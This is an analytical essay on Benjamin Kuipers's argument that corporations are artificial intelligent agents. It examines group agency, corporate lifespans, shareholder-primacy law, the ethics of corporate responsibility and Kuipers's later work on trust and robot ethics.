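# Benjamin Kuipers on Corporations as Artificial Intelligent Agents

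## In what sense does Kuipers call a corporation an artificial intelligence?

Benjamin Kuipers, an American computer scientist now emeritus at the University of Michigan, has worked on artificial intelligence and robotics for more than fifty years. He studied at MIT under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and spent most of his career on how a machine could represent common-sense knowledge of the physical world. As Mackenzie recounts in *A Focus on Trust*, he turned to ethics as he neared retirement age. Kuipers (2012) argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that people already share their world with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations.

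Kuipers wrote this short position paper, which has no data or formal model of its own, for Collective Intelligence 2012, the first conference of that name. The conference met at MIT from 18 to 20 April, and he posted the paper online on the opening day. According to the CCC Blog, a computing-research news site, the organisers received over 100 papers and chose 18 for presentation, including his. Kuipers (2026), in *Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543*, still assigns it for a lecture called "Corporations as intelligent agents" in his course on ethics for AI and robotics.

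Kuipers opens by mentioning the Singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) and takeover by robots, and he calls the risks of both "very small". He borrows AI's theory of agents, which covers what an agent is, where it keeps its knowledge, and how it gets from knowledge to action. He then applies this theory to corporations, concludes that they are agents, and asks what rights and responsibilities such agents should have in a society they share with people.

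### The words of the title

"Artificial" is the easiest term to justify, because the state creates a corporation through a particular kind of legal agreement. The corporation can then own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and be prosecuted and punished for crimes.

Kuipers describes a "genus" of corporate entities, which he defines as legal constructs, made up of other intelligent agents, that can act as agents on their own behalf. Its species include for-profit corporations, non-profits, unions, churches and governments. He admits that the boundaries of the genus are hard to draw. A government, for example, fits the definition well enough, but it is odd to describe it as something the state created by legal agreement. This hardly matters for the species he cares about most, the for-profit corporation, because its charter settles whether it exists. A for-profit corporation also has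 an unusually explicit goal, which is to increase shareholder value, meaning the company's financial worth to its owners.

Kuipers calls a corporation intelligent because it fits the definition of an intelligent agent he takes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which is something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. A company gathers information about its environment, has goals, makes plans to reach them and spends resources to carry the plans out. Kuipers adds that an agent must also represent knowledge and draw inferences from it. Some of a company's knowledge is in databases, reports and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its employees, including their knowledge of the corporate culture, or how things are done at that firm. Some inference follows set business processes. The rest starts with one person's decision, which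 other suitable members check against the company's goals, priorities and values before anyone acts on it.

Kuipers thinks corporations are unlikely to be conscious, and so they lack a conscience. He thinks they also lack imagination, the ability to envision something that does not yet exist, so Apple had to rely on Steve Jobs for it.

A corporation consists of people somewhat as a person consists of cells, tissues and organs. In the slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, Kuipers calls people "essential, but replaceable" parts. He also separates agency from intelligence, which the paper runs together. He says that a corporate entity is a distinct *agent* from its people, but that its *intelligence* is "only partly" distinct from theirs, because corporate problem-solving takes place in human heads, organised by business processes. This answer is more careful than anything in the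 paper. It commits him to the view that a corporation has its own goals and makes its own decisions, although people do nearly all of its thinking. He adds that corporations need human intelligence as a component "at least for now", and in the paper he imagines the limiting case, perhaps a financial firm, with no human workers or shareholders.

Kuipers calls corporations "ecologically successful" because of the advantages he thinks they have over people. They have no fixed lifespan, so they can benefit from compound interest, which only becomes powerful after several decades. They can accumulate wealth without limit and turn it into political influence. Founding a company is much faster than raising a person to adulthood. Companies can also split, merge and own one another, and a dummy company can hide who is responsible for what. He thinks giants such as Exxon or Halliburton negotiate with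 sovereign states as peers, and are weaker than a few states but stronger than most. He offers no measure of this relative strength. He relies heavily on Thom Hartmann's *Unequal Protection*, a popular book hostile to corporate rights, for his claims about wealth and legal advantage.

### A legal agent and not a person

Kuipers is emphatic that none of this makes a corporation a person. He quotes and rejects Mitt Romney's line from the 2011 presidential campaign, "Corporations are people!" In his view, only individual human beings are persons. He thinks the lawyers' term "legal person" has drifted so far from the ordinary meaning of "person" that it misleads, and he proposes "legal agent" instead.

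His history of the term is less reliable. He writes that people usually trace corporate personhood to an 1886 Supreme Court case, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, but that the statement appears only in the headnote, a court reporter's summary with no legal force. He is right about this, but the headnote concerned whether the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection covers corporations. Corporations could own property, make contracts and sue long before that. In 1819, Chief Justice John Marshall was already describing the corporation as an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". The headnote's lack of legal force therefore weakens the basis for some of the constitutional rights that companies later won, but doesn't affect the legal capacities on which Kuipers bases his definition.

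He also overstates *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision on political spending. He describes its "explicit purpose" as letting corporations use their wealth to influence voters, and his slides include the phrase "unlimited political contributions". The Court did let corporations spend as much as they like on their own political messages, but it did so on free speech grounds and left in place the ban on direct corporate contributions to federal candidates. His broader point, that corporate money can now reach voters with few legal limits, still holds.

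Marshall's phrase belongs to one side of an old dispute. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality and AI, contrasts the fiction and concession theories, on which a corporation exists because a legislature wills it, with the realist theory, on which it attains some reality of its own. Kuipers draws on both sides without saying so. The word "artificial" comes from the concession side, but a charter can't by itself give a company goals, knowledge or decisions. If a shell company has a valid charter and one owner, its only goals, knowledge and decisions are the owner's. Kuipers accepts this, describing independent agency as a spectrum on which a tiny corporation is effectively indistinguishable from its creators. The claim that large corporations are agents in their own right therefore needs an argument based on how they work.

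### How much does the textbook definition prove?

Calling a corporation an agent doesn't establish much by itself, because the definition Kuipers quotes from Russell and Norvig covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out that if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, then every computer program is an agent. They proposed a stricter definition, under which an autonomous agent must be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and so affect what it senses later. They acknowledge that a thermostat meets this definition, but a payroll program doesn't, because its output doesn't normally change its later input and it is inactive between runs.

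Textbook writers know this and accept it. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists a worm, a lamp and a corporation among its example agents. Russell and Norvig, in a passage that Franklin and Graesser quote, call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. In their 2022 edition, which I2AI's *Environments & Agents* quotes, they write that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent but that this would hardly help anyone understand it. They add that AI works at the end of the spectrum where artefacts have significant computing resources and must make nontrivial decisions.

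Kuipers is right that corporations meet the definition, but so do thermostats. Large companies are more interesting examples because, as he adds, they store knowledge and check their inferences. This shows that intelligent activity goes on inside a company and that somebody has organised it. A sceptic can accept all of this and still hold that the employees are the only agents in the company.

### Apple without Jobs

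Kuipers answers the sceptic with the example of Apple's break with Steve Jobs in 1985. Apple was able to fire its founder, he writes, and "if they were the same agent, this would not have been possible." More generally, he writes that few large corporations are controlled by one person, and that a founder or chief executive stays only as long as the others see his or her actions as consistent with the company's goals.

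Kuipers anticipates the objection that one group of managers simply beat another. He agrees that the ousting was a political process among "very human senior managers", but says it was also the mechanism by which Apple made a decision. He compares it to a model of visual attention that Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman published in 1985. In the model, many candidates compete through excitatory signals, which push a neuron towards firing, and inhibitory signals, which hold it back. One candidate wins, and a single neuron downstream becomes active. We still say that a person paid attention to something, even though this competition took place.

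The first half of the argument is valid, but it shows only that Apple was not Jobs. A chess club can also expel its founder, and few people would conclude that the club has a mind. "Apple" might still be a name for whichever managers were winning. The neuron analogy doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that Apple is an agent, which is the point in question. We readily describe the neurons' contest as a person's decision because we already have overwhelming reason to treat a human being as an agent, and the argument was supposed to supply such a reason for Apple. Unlike neurons, the managers also had their own views about whether Jobs should go.

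*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) supplies part of the missing reason. Christian List, a philosopher, developed the best-known theory of group agents with Philip Pettit. Group agents are organisations whose goals and judgments are not simply those of their members. For List, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the second in light of the first. He judges whether a collective has such states by whether they are needed to explain its behaviour. If social scientists cannot make sense of a firm's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it is one. Economists model firms as rational profit-maximisers, and List observes that a firm may fit that model better than any human being does. A crowd of pedestrians fails the test because calling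 it an agent explains nothing. A thermostat presumably fails too, because a heating engineer can explain its workings completely without mentioning desires.

The strength of this justification depends on the word "cannot". Economists might treat firms as agents only because tracking thousands of employees is impractical, in which case the firm's agency is a convenience. List himself calls the justification "provisional". Philosophers still disagree about collective agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes it as well established in the literature but "less axiomatic" than individual agency. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), subtitled "Do Groups Really Exist?", sets an evolutionary account of how people coordinate against List and Pettit's theory.

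### A decision that no director supports

The discursive dilemma, as List and Pettit call it, is a better argument for distinct agency than the Apple case, and it can be illustrated with only three people and a vote.

Suppose a company makes brake parts and has a board of three directors. Its policy is to recall a part if and only if the part is defective and that kind of defect could injure someone. The directors judge as follows.

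| | Is the part defective? | Could such a defect injure someone? | Recall it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although every director is consistent, the board reaches inconsistent conclusions by majority vote. It holds that the part is defective, that the defect is dangerous, and that there should be no recall, which goes against its own policy. A company has to resolve this contradiction if it is to justify itself to regulators and courts, and to act sensibly next month on what it decided this month.

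The company has two simple ways to resolve this. The board can vote only on whether to recall the part, in which case there is no recall and the company has no coherent reason to give for that. Or it can vote on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow, in which case the company recalls the part even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. With the second method, the company can even recall the part when no director thinks it should. This happens if there is a third condition, such as that no cheaper repair would work, and each director rejects a different one of the three, because each condition then passes by two votes to one.

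List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. When a group has to judge at least two independent questions and a conclusion that depends on them jointly, no procedure can simultaneously handle every consistent combination of individual opinions, count the members equally, settle each question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone, and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments. To be consistent, a group must give up one of the other conditions, and the natural choice is settling each question separately. The consequence for agency, according to List, is that the group's judgment on an issue is then not always determined by the members' judgments on that issue, and in extreme cases no member shares it.

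The three-condition recall avoids an objection to the Apple example, where a sceptic could say that the 1985 decision belonged to the managers who wanted Jobs out. In the recall case, no faction wanted the outcome. Anyone who wants to predict what the company will do has to look at the company's commitments, because each of the three directors would give the wrong answer if asked "should we recall it?"

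The directors' votes on the conditions, together with the voting rule, still fix the outcome, as List accepts, so nothing beyond them is needed to explain it. The argument also applies only to organisations that decide by reasons and hold themselves to the result. Where a dominant chief executive makes the decisions, the company's judgment is the chief executive's judgment. And directors who can see the recall coming may misreport their view on one of the conditions to stop it. So the argument shows that some organisations have a distinct point of view, and how distinct it is depends on how far their procedures bind their members. That fits Kuipers's spectrum quite well. He also says that members check a proposal against the company's goals and values before anyone acts, which is the kind of procedure the argument needs. He doesn't cite List and Pettit, though their book *Group Agency* had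 come out the year before.

The corporation is still far from having a mind in any richer sense, since a spreadsheet could apply the board's voting rule. People supplied the intelligence needed to judge whether the part was defective, so the corporation's intelligence is only partly artificial.

### How long do the immortals live?

Kuipers's remaining claim, which can be tested with data, is that a corporate entity is "potentially immortal" because its existence isn't normally tied to a set period or to any member's lifetime. He grants that it can starve, merge with another entity or fall prey to one.

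Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, analysed about 26,500 publicly traded companies in a North American database covering 1950 to 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the database and as dead when it stopped. The deaths fit a model in which a company's chance of disappearing in the next year is about the same whatever its age. If that yearly rate is λ, the share of companies left after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and half are gone after (ln 2)/λ years. Leaving out the companies that were still alive when the records ended biases the half-life downwards, to about 7 years. The three methods that include them give between 10.5 and 12 years.

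In one respect this supports Kuipers. A company in the data that has traded for fifty years is about as likely to survive another year as one that has traded for five, and there is no equivalent of the human limit of a century or so. But at the rate behind the 12-year figure, only about one listed company in ten would survive for forty years, so few reach the decades in which compound interest is supposed to give them their edge over people. *Die Another Day* (2015), a report from the consultancy BCG's Henderson Institute, found that the average age at death of US-listed companies had nearly halved in three decades and that only a few reached their fifties or sixties.

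Very long lives are harder to estimate. Daepp and colleagues put a company's chance of lasting a century at about 4.5 in 100,000, using a death rate of roughly 0.1 a year, close to the one they got by leaving out the survivors. Their maximum-likelihood rate of 0.058, which includes the survivors, gives a chance of about 3 in 1,000, more than sixty times as high. They acknowledge that their extrapolation is hard to reconcile with the companies in Japan and Europe that have lasted for hundreds of years. The Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, supposedly the longest-lived, began in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

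The meaning of "death" also matters for Kuipers's argument. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Another 15% are companies that left the stock exchange. In a merger, the factories, patents, staff and money usually carry on inside another firm. So corporate wealth may well be as durable as Kuipers says, but the particular agent that held it is usually gone within a couple of decades. He could reply that the figures cover only listed companies, which are easy to buy, while he was writing about corporate entities of all kinds. Some churches, universities and governments have lasted for many centuries, though they are not the kinds he worries about most.

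## Why would corporations be less bound by morality than people, and can that change?

Every society relies on people to behave better than the law requires. Kuipers gives the example of Scrooge, who breaks no law but treats everyone around him with contempt. The police can't do anything about him, but his neighbours can show their disapproval, which may shame him into changing. Parents prepare children for this by teaching them when to feel shame and guilt. Most people also feel empathy, which encourages them to treat others as they would like to be treated.

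Kuipers doubts that shame, guilt and empathy work on a corporation, because only a conscious being can have feelings and a corporation is probably not conscious. It therefore has no conscience, which he defines as the ability to understand, feel and regret what one has done wrong.

A corporation can be restrained without having feelings, so this argument is incomplete. A company that loses customers over a scandal has a reason to change, whether or not it feels anything. But it has no reason to behave well when nobody is watching, or when misconduct earns more than the bad publicity costs. The people who run the company can also feel ashamed of its misconduct, so Kuipers must also assume that their feelings have little influence on what the company does.

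Kuipers describes the result using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Children begin by avoiding punishment and pursuing their own interests, later respond to what others expect of them, and may eventually act on principle. Kuipers thinks many companies have stopped at the self-interest stage, near the bottom. Such a company obeys the law only to the extent that punishment would reduce shareholder value. It may treat fines as a cost of doing business, or lobby to change the law.

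Kohlberg classified people by the reasons they gave for their moral judgments, so his work is a poor fit for an argument about feelings. A company can have reasons without anyone feeling guilty, because its board can adopt a principle, publish it and turn down deals that would break it. A corporation could therefore move up Kohlberg's scale without becoming conscious, which fits Kuipers's hopes for corporations better than it fits his argument about shame.

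The legal scholar Joel Bakan charged in 2003 that corporations behave like psychopaths. Kuipers accepts that this may be true of some companies, "and possibly many", but denies that it has to be. If the law forced directors to put profit above everything else, a company couldn't behave well even if everyone in it wanted to, so Kuipers tries to show that the law gives directors more freedom than that.

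### What company law allows

People who think the law does require this usually quote *Dodge v. Ford*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Roe (2021) recounts the case in the paper *Dodge v. Ford*. The Dodge brothers owned a tenth of the Ford Motor Company. When Henry Ford cut the dividend while building an enormous factory at River Rouge, they sued to get the money and stop the construction. Ford said he wanted to do good for everybody "and incidentally to make money". The court let him build but made the company pay a very large dividend, reasoning that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders".

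Kuipers compares it with three later cases from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Courts there start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in the company's best interests.

- *Unocal* (1985) asked more of directors who were fighting off a hostile takeover. They had to show that the bid was a threat and that their response was reasonable, and they could consider its effects on creditors, customers, employees and the community.
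- *Revlon* (1986) held that once the sale of a company is inevitable, these other interests drop out and the board must get the highest price.
- *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) went against the founders of Craigslist, who had tried to protect their company's culture at the expense of eBay, a shareholder. The court held that pursuing other people's interests "must lead at some point to value for stockholders".

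Kuipers concludes that directors of a continuing business may consider people other than shareholders, and values other than profit, as long as they can justify this by its long-term value to shareholders. For example, a company with a lot of farmland or coastal property could justify spending heavily to address climate change.

Kuipers cites Lynn Stout, a law professor who wanted her colleagues to stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford*. In *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (2008), a debate with Macey, she argued that no modern jurisdiction requires directors to maximise shareholder wealth. She had dismissed the case's famous passage as "an offhand remark". Stephen Bainbridge replied in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that the passage was part of the ruling, because the court relied on it to order the dividend.

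Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, wrote more bluntly in a 2015 article, quoted in Climateer Investing (2016), that directors must make stockholder welfare their "sole end" and may consider other interests only as a means to it. Strine (2024) still agrees "passionately" with the scholars who want directors to serve other groups too, but fears that claiming this is already the law will get in the way of changing it.

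Kuipers cites Stout, but he ends up with Strine's rule, which lets directors consider employees and customers as a means of benefiting stockholders. According to Miller (2023), English courts were already applying this rule in 1864 and 1876. Kuipers has therefore described how shareholder primacy normally works, not an exception to it. He wants corporations to follow the Golden Rule, which he takes to mean caring about people for their own sake and not just as "instruments and obstacles". Strine's rule falls short of that standard, because directors who look after employees in order to benefit stockholders are still treating them as instruments.

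In practice, directors have more freedom than this suggests, because courts rarely second-guess them. In the Delaware ruling *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) separates the standard of conduct, what the law expects of directors, from the standard of review, the test a court applies to their decisions. Legal History Blog's *Henderson, Everything Old is New Again* (2007) uses a similar distinction to interpret *Dodge*. On that reading, shareholder wealth is the standard of conduct, but the business judgment rule protects many decisions that depart from it. So Strine is right about what directors owe, and Stout is close to right about what courts will let them do, provided they don't announce, as Ford did, that profit is incidental.

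But directors who are free to behave well don't have to. In the case that Laster decided, a shareholder of Meta argued that most shareholders own shares in many companies, and so lose money when Meta harms the wider economy. His complaint cited reports that Meta's own research had found Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, and that Meta took no action because young users were vital to its revenue. Laster had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, but he dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company. If a factory can profit by polluting, its owners keep the gains while the neighbours bear most of the harm. Lawmakers can respond with regulation or a tax, and a company's founders can write different duties into its charter.

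### A charter with a second purpose

Since 2013, the year after Kuipers's paper, Delaware has offered a ready-made charter of this kind for public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. Directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, that public benefit, and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

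In July 2026 a Delaware court ruled for the first time on whether directors of a public benefit corporation must get the highest price when control of the company changes hands. MPower Financing, which finances international students, had run short of cash, and Drakes Landing Associates challenged a financing deal that MPower's board had approved. The court held that this duty, known as the *Revlon* duty, does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation, according to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*. Directors of an ordinary company consider only the stockholders at this point, which is often when employees and customers have the most to lose.

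This legal form is the closest thing yet to what Kuipers wanted, because it lets directors treat other people's interests as ends, though it does much less to make them do so. The court dismissed the case under the statute's safe harbour, which protects a balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". It would also protect directors who gave the public benefit very little weight. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, so an employee or neighbour who loses out has no claim under the statute.

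The rule Kuipers described still applies to ordinary companies. Delaware overhauled its company law in 2025, and its Supreme Court upheld the changes in February 2026. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*, the provisions at issue protect deals with controlling stockholders if the deals follow certain procedures. They don't change whom directors are supposed to serve.

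### Does responsibility pay?

Whether an ordinary company behaves well depends a lot on whether doing so is profitable. The classic reason not to worry about this is Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the idea that businesses pursuing their own interests compete to give customers better value. Kuipers objects that this allows companies to treat people as instruments, which we would consider immoral in a person. That doesn't quite answer Smith, whose point was that selfish motives can have good results. Pollution is a better objection, since it can harm people who aren't customers.

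Kuipers also argues that social responsibility is long-term self-interest. He is answering the claim that socially responsible behaviour wastes resources and that competition will eliminate it, for which he cites Milton Friedman's 1970 essay on the social responsibility of business. He says ethical rules may encode lessons about what works in the long run that nobody would discover by looking at one decision at a time. For example, when everyone agrees to drive on the right, each driver gives up a little freedom and traffic becomes much faster and safer. Similarly, taxes paid for the interstate highways and the Internet, which created far more wealth than they cost.

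Friedman's main argument, which Kuipers doesn't address, was that executives who spend company money on social causes are spending other people's money. Friedman didn't object to good works that benefit the company in the long run, though he thought it hypocritical to call them social responsibility. So he and Kuipers disagree more about how often good behaviour benefits a company than about what a company should do.

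Kuipers's examples don't settle this. Once other people drive on the right, it is in each driver's interest to do the same, and taxpayers had no choice about funding the highways. Many corporate harms fit neither case. Suppose a hundred companies each own 1% of the coastal property threatened by rising seas, and each could spend $1 million on a measure that prevents $50 million of damage across all the property. If they all act, each company pays $1 million and saves $50 million. But each company's own measure saves it only $500,000, and a company that leaves the work to the other 99 saves $49.5 million without spending anything. No board could justify the spending by its value to its own shareholders, however far ahead it looked, because most of the benefit goes to other companies.

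Kuipers also makes two claims about natural selection among companies that seem to conflict. Early in the paper he writes that evolution "ensures" that surviving corporations focus on accumulating and protecting wealth. Later he finds it plausible that evolution will eventually select for responsible companies, and suggests that short-sighted ones may die out much as feudal states lost their importance. The two claims are compatible if they apply to different timescales. He writes in his slides that the market sorts things out "only in the very long run", with very heavy losses "in time and blood".

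But time isn't enough. In the coastal example, a company that does nothing always finishes $1 million ahead of a neighbour that acts, so competition favours it in every round. Kuipers mentions, only in parentheses, that to change this responsible companies would also have to "compel each other" to follow the rules. That requires enforceable agreements or legislation, and he has already warned that corporations use their wealth to influence legislation.

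The evidence on competition is mixed. Roe argues that competitive firms are "often straitjacketed", and that the firms most responsive to pressure for social responsibility tend to have a lot of market power. He cites a study that found more corporate social responsibility in monopolies than in highly competitive industries, but acknowledges others have found the opposite. If Roe is right, responsible behaviour survives best where competitive pressure is weakest, which counts against Kuipers's argument about the long run.

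### What Henry Ford's wages bought

Kuipers's main example of responsibility that was profitable is Henry Ford. "It is said", he writes, that Ford paid his workers several times the prevailing wage so they could afford his cars, and that this helped create the American middle class and made the company rich.

The record is less flattering to Ford because the raise came with conditions. Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, found that Ford raised minimum pay from about $2.34 a day to $5 in January 1914. The company also cut the working day from nine hours to eight. But the new rate excluded women and most men under 22, and later anyone with less than six months at the company. Inspectors visited workers' homes to check that the workers were clean, sober and thrifty.

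Car sales to the workforce could not have paid for the raise either. The company expected the raise to add $10 million to its costs in 1914. If all of its roughly 14,000 workers had bought a $600 car that year, the sales would have brought in about $8.4 million, before subtracting the cost of making the cars. Ford did say that high wages were good for business in general, but his workers were a tiny part of his market, since the company was already making almost 250,000 cars a year.

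Ford had more immediate reasons for the raise. Turnover in 1913 was 370%, so the company had to hire more than 50,000 men to keep fewer than 14,000 jobs filled, and on an average day a tenth of the workforce was absent. Raff and Summers think the raise was mainly a response to problems like these, and they report that productivity and profits rose afterwards. Ford later called it "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made". Roe puts more weight on keeping out the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. The motive is still in dispute, since Raff (2009), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, rejects the theories that high wages pay for themselves by increasing output.

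The case supports the modest claim that treating workers better can be profitable, but it is a poor example of a company sacrificing for society and being rewarded decades later. Ford also had a near-monopoly on cheap cars, which made it much easier to be generous.

### Borrowing a conscience from the staff

Kuipers has one proposal for giving a corporation something like a conscience. He suggests that a company might cultivate and use its members' sense of moral responsibility, and not subordinate it to a simple goal like "Profit above all!" He compares this to Apple, which had no imagination of its own and used Steve Jobs's. He doesn't explain how a company would carry out the proposal, and at the end of his slides he says we don't yet know how to make corporations share responsibility for society.

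I think the comparison with imagination hides the main difficulty.

A company that pursues profit has a reason to look for imagination like Jobs's, which makes money, but less reason to look for a conscience, which often costs money. In Kuipers's account, members check each proposal against the company's goals, and internal checks and balances do "a pretty good job" of stopping even a chief executive from substantially changing its priorities. Kuipers offers these checks as evidence that the company is a distinct agent, but they can also filter out an employee's moral objection.

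A board that votes separately on whether a product is legal, safe and honestly advertised can also approve a sale that every director opposes, just as the brake-parts board could order a recall that no director wanted.

People may also act on their moral sense less when they decide in groups. Kuipers offers no evidence on this, but a later, independent experiment tested it. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) gave 252 people, mainly students, a choice between €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice were healthy surplus animals that a laboratory would otherwise have gassed. Of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. Of these, 58.6% took the money, and every group's mice died.

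Falk and colleagues attribute the increase to people's beliefs about whether their choice would matter. Those who thought someone else in the group would probably take the money were more likely to take it themselves. A second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to a children's cancer charity, and again more people chose the money in groups (58.3%) than when deciding alone (39.7%). When people repeated the choice, the group figure rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the figure for people deciding alone hardly changed.

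The rule caused much more of the harm than the change in people's behaviour did. If the members of a group had behaved exactly like the people who decided alone, the chance of all eight refusing the money would have been 0.54⁸, or less than 1%, so almost every group would still have killed its mice.

The experiment had no bosses, careers or corporate culture, so it can't show how large the effect is inside a company. But the excuse it tested is familiar in companies. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped conceal Enron's losses, as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO", though he added that this was no excuse. It is easy to think that someone else would do the job in an organisation whose people are, in Kuipers's phrase, "essential, but replaceable".

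A company that wanted to use its members' moral sense could reverse the rule and let a single objector stop an action. Toyota has long let assembly-line workers pull a cord that can halt the line when they see a defect. A company seems less likely to give workers the same power over a profitable product. Workers who expect a colleague to object may also not object themselves.

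## What lessons does the argument hold for the ethics of AI?

In 2012 Kuipers used ideas from AI to explain corporations and said little about how to build a machine. When he took up that question a few years later, he dropped a central concern of the earlier paper, his doubt that a corporation could behave responsibly if it couldn't feel shame or guilt. A robot presumably can't feel them either, but Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, thinks engineers can still design robots to follow society's norms, and that this "does not require them to be true moral agents". People will refuse to share the roads or their homes with a robot that behaves badly. Its designer, manufacturer and owner will care about that even though the robot won't, and Kuipers thinks this is enough for now.

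The same reasoning would apply to a corporation, whose owners and managers also care about losing customers or a licence. In *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, a chapter of an Oxford handbook, Kuipers (2020) writes that as robots and large corporations increasingly act as autonomous agents, they become members of society, and so they must meet the requirements of ethics and show that they deserve trust.

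In the 2018 article Kuipers sketches how a robot might do this. It would store cases, each containing a situation, an action, the resulting situation, and a judgment of whether it was good or bad. In an emergency the robot would find the most similar cases and adapt what worked. Afterwards, with more time, it would judge the outcome and store a new case. Over longer periods it would turn clusters of similar cases into rules. This is a research proposal, and he lists many open problems with it.

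Kuipers uses the example of a self-driving car that must hit either a pedestrian or a barrier. He thinks the useful lesson comes from an earlier moment, which he calls the upstream decision point. A good driver avoids having to choose whom to kill by slowing down when the street narrows.

In the 2020 chapter, Kuipers also describes Google and Facebook as distributed intelligent systems, which makes it hard to separate the company from its software. He proposes that any organisation that collects and analyses personal data should have a fiduciary duty to use the data in the best interest of the people it describes. Directors already owe a fiduciary duty to stockholders, so his proposal would need legislation strong enough to prohibit some profitable uses of data.

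### From ethics to resources

Kuipers explains ethics by starting from what a society needs in order to thrive, whereas people usually start with ethics and treat trust as something that good behaviour earns. A society needs resources, and it gets many of them through cooperation, because people can produce more together than separately. But anyone who cooperates is vulnerable to a partner who does less than their share or takes more. Cooperation therefore requires trust, which Kuipers, following the management literature, defines as accepting vulnerability because one expects others to behave well. Trust is beneficial only if the others deserve it, and ethics is how a society teaches its members to be trustworthy and to recognise who else is.

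In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers (2022) adds a second way that trust can lead to more resources, through social norms such as driving on the right. Drivers who can count on strangers to follow the norm save resources they would otherwise use to protect themselves and recover from crashes.

Kuipers discusses *Cooperation Without Trust?*, in which Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi argue that a lot of successful cooperation involves no trust. He replies that they define trust too narrowly, as a belief that the other person has taken our interests to heart. But he accepts that a credible threat of punishment can replace trust, because it removes the vulnerability. This exception is important for corporations, since a customer who can sue a bank doesn't need to believe that the bank is good. Kuipers thinks society at large relies mostly on voluntary compliance, but dealings between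 a person and a company may rely on it much less.

Using the word "trust" for both relationships is also risky. Schneier (2023), in *AI and Trust*, separates interpersonal trust from social trust and predicts that people will think of AIs as friends when they are services. He expects the corporations that control the AIs to take advantage of this mistake. Kuipers's definition comes from research on people who can judge each other's intentions. A neighbour's friendly manner is some evidence of their intentions, but a program's friendly manner is very little evidence of the intentions of the company that designed it to be friendly.

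Cooperation can also harm everyone outside the group. Kuipers (2023), in *AI and Society*, acknowledges that a society full of trust may still treat others badly. A price-fixing cartel, for example, depends on its members trusting each other.

### Changing the Prisoner's Dilemma

Kuipers's main example of how trust can disappear is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two partners in crime separately and offer each the same deal. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other gets four years. If both stay silent, they get one year each, and if both testify, they get three. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the partner, and testifying counts as defecting. Each pair in the table lists your utility first and your partner's second, with each year in prison counting as −1.

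| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| You defect | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

You save a year by defecting, whatever your partner does. The same is true for your partner, so two players who maximise their own utility each serve three years when they could have served one.

Kuipers blames the model, because it has no place for trustworthiness. He adds 1 to a player's utility for cooperating and subtracts 1 for defecting:

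| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| You defect | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Now cooperating is better by 1 whatever your partner does, and both players serve one year.

The result depends on the size of the adjustment. Suppose cooperating adds a bonus *b* to your payoff and defecting subtracts a penalty *p*. If your partner cooperates, cooperating is better when −1 + *b* is greater than 0 − *p*. If your partner defects, cooperating is better when −4 + *b* is greater than −3 − *p*. Both conditions reduce to *b* + *p* > 1. The bonus and penalty must add up to more than one year in prison, because defecting saves a year. Kuipers's add up to 2, so cooperating becomes the better choice. If they added up to 0.8, defecting would still be better.

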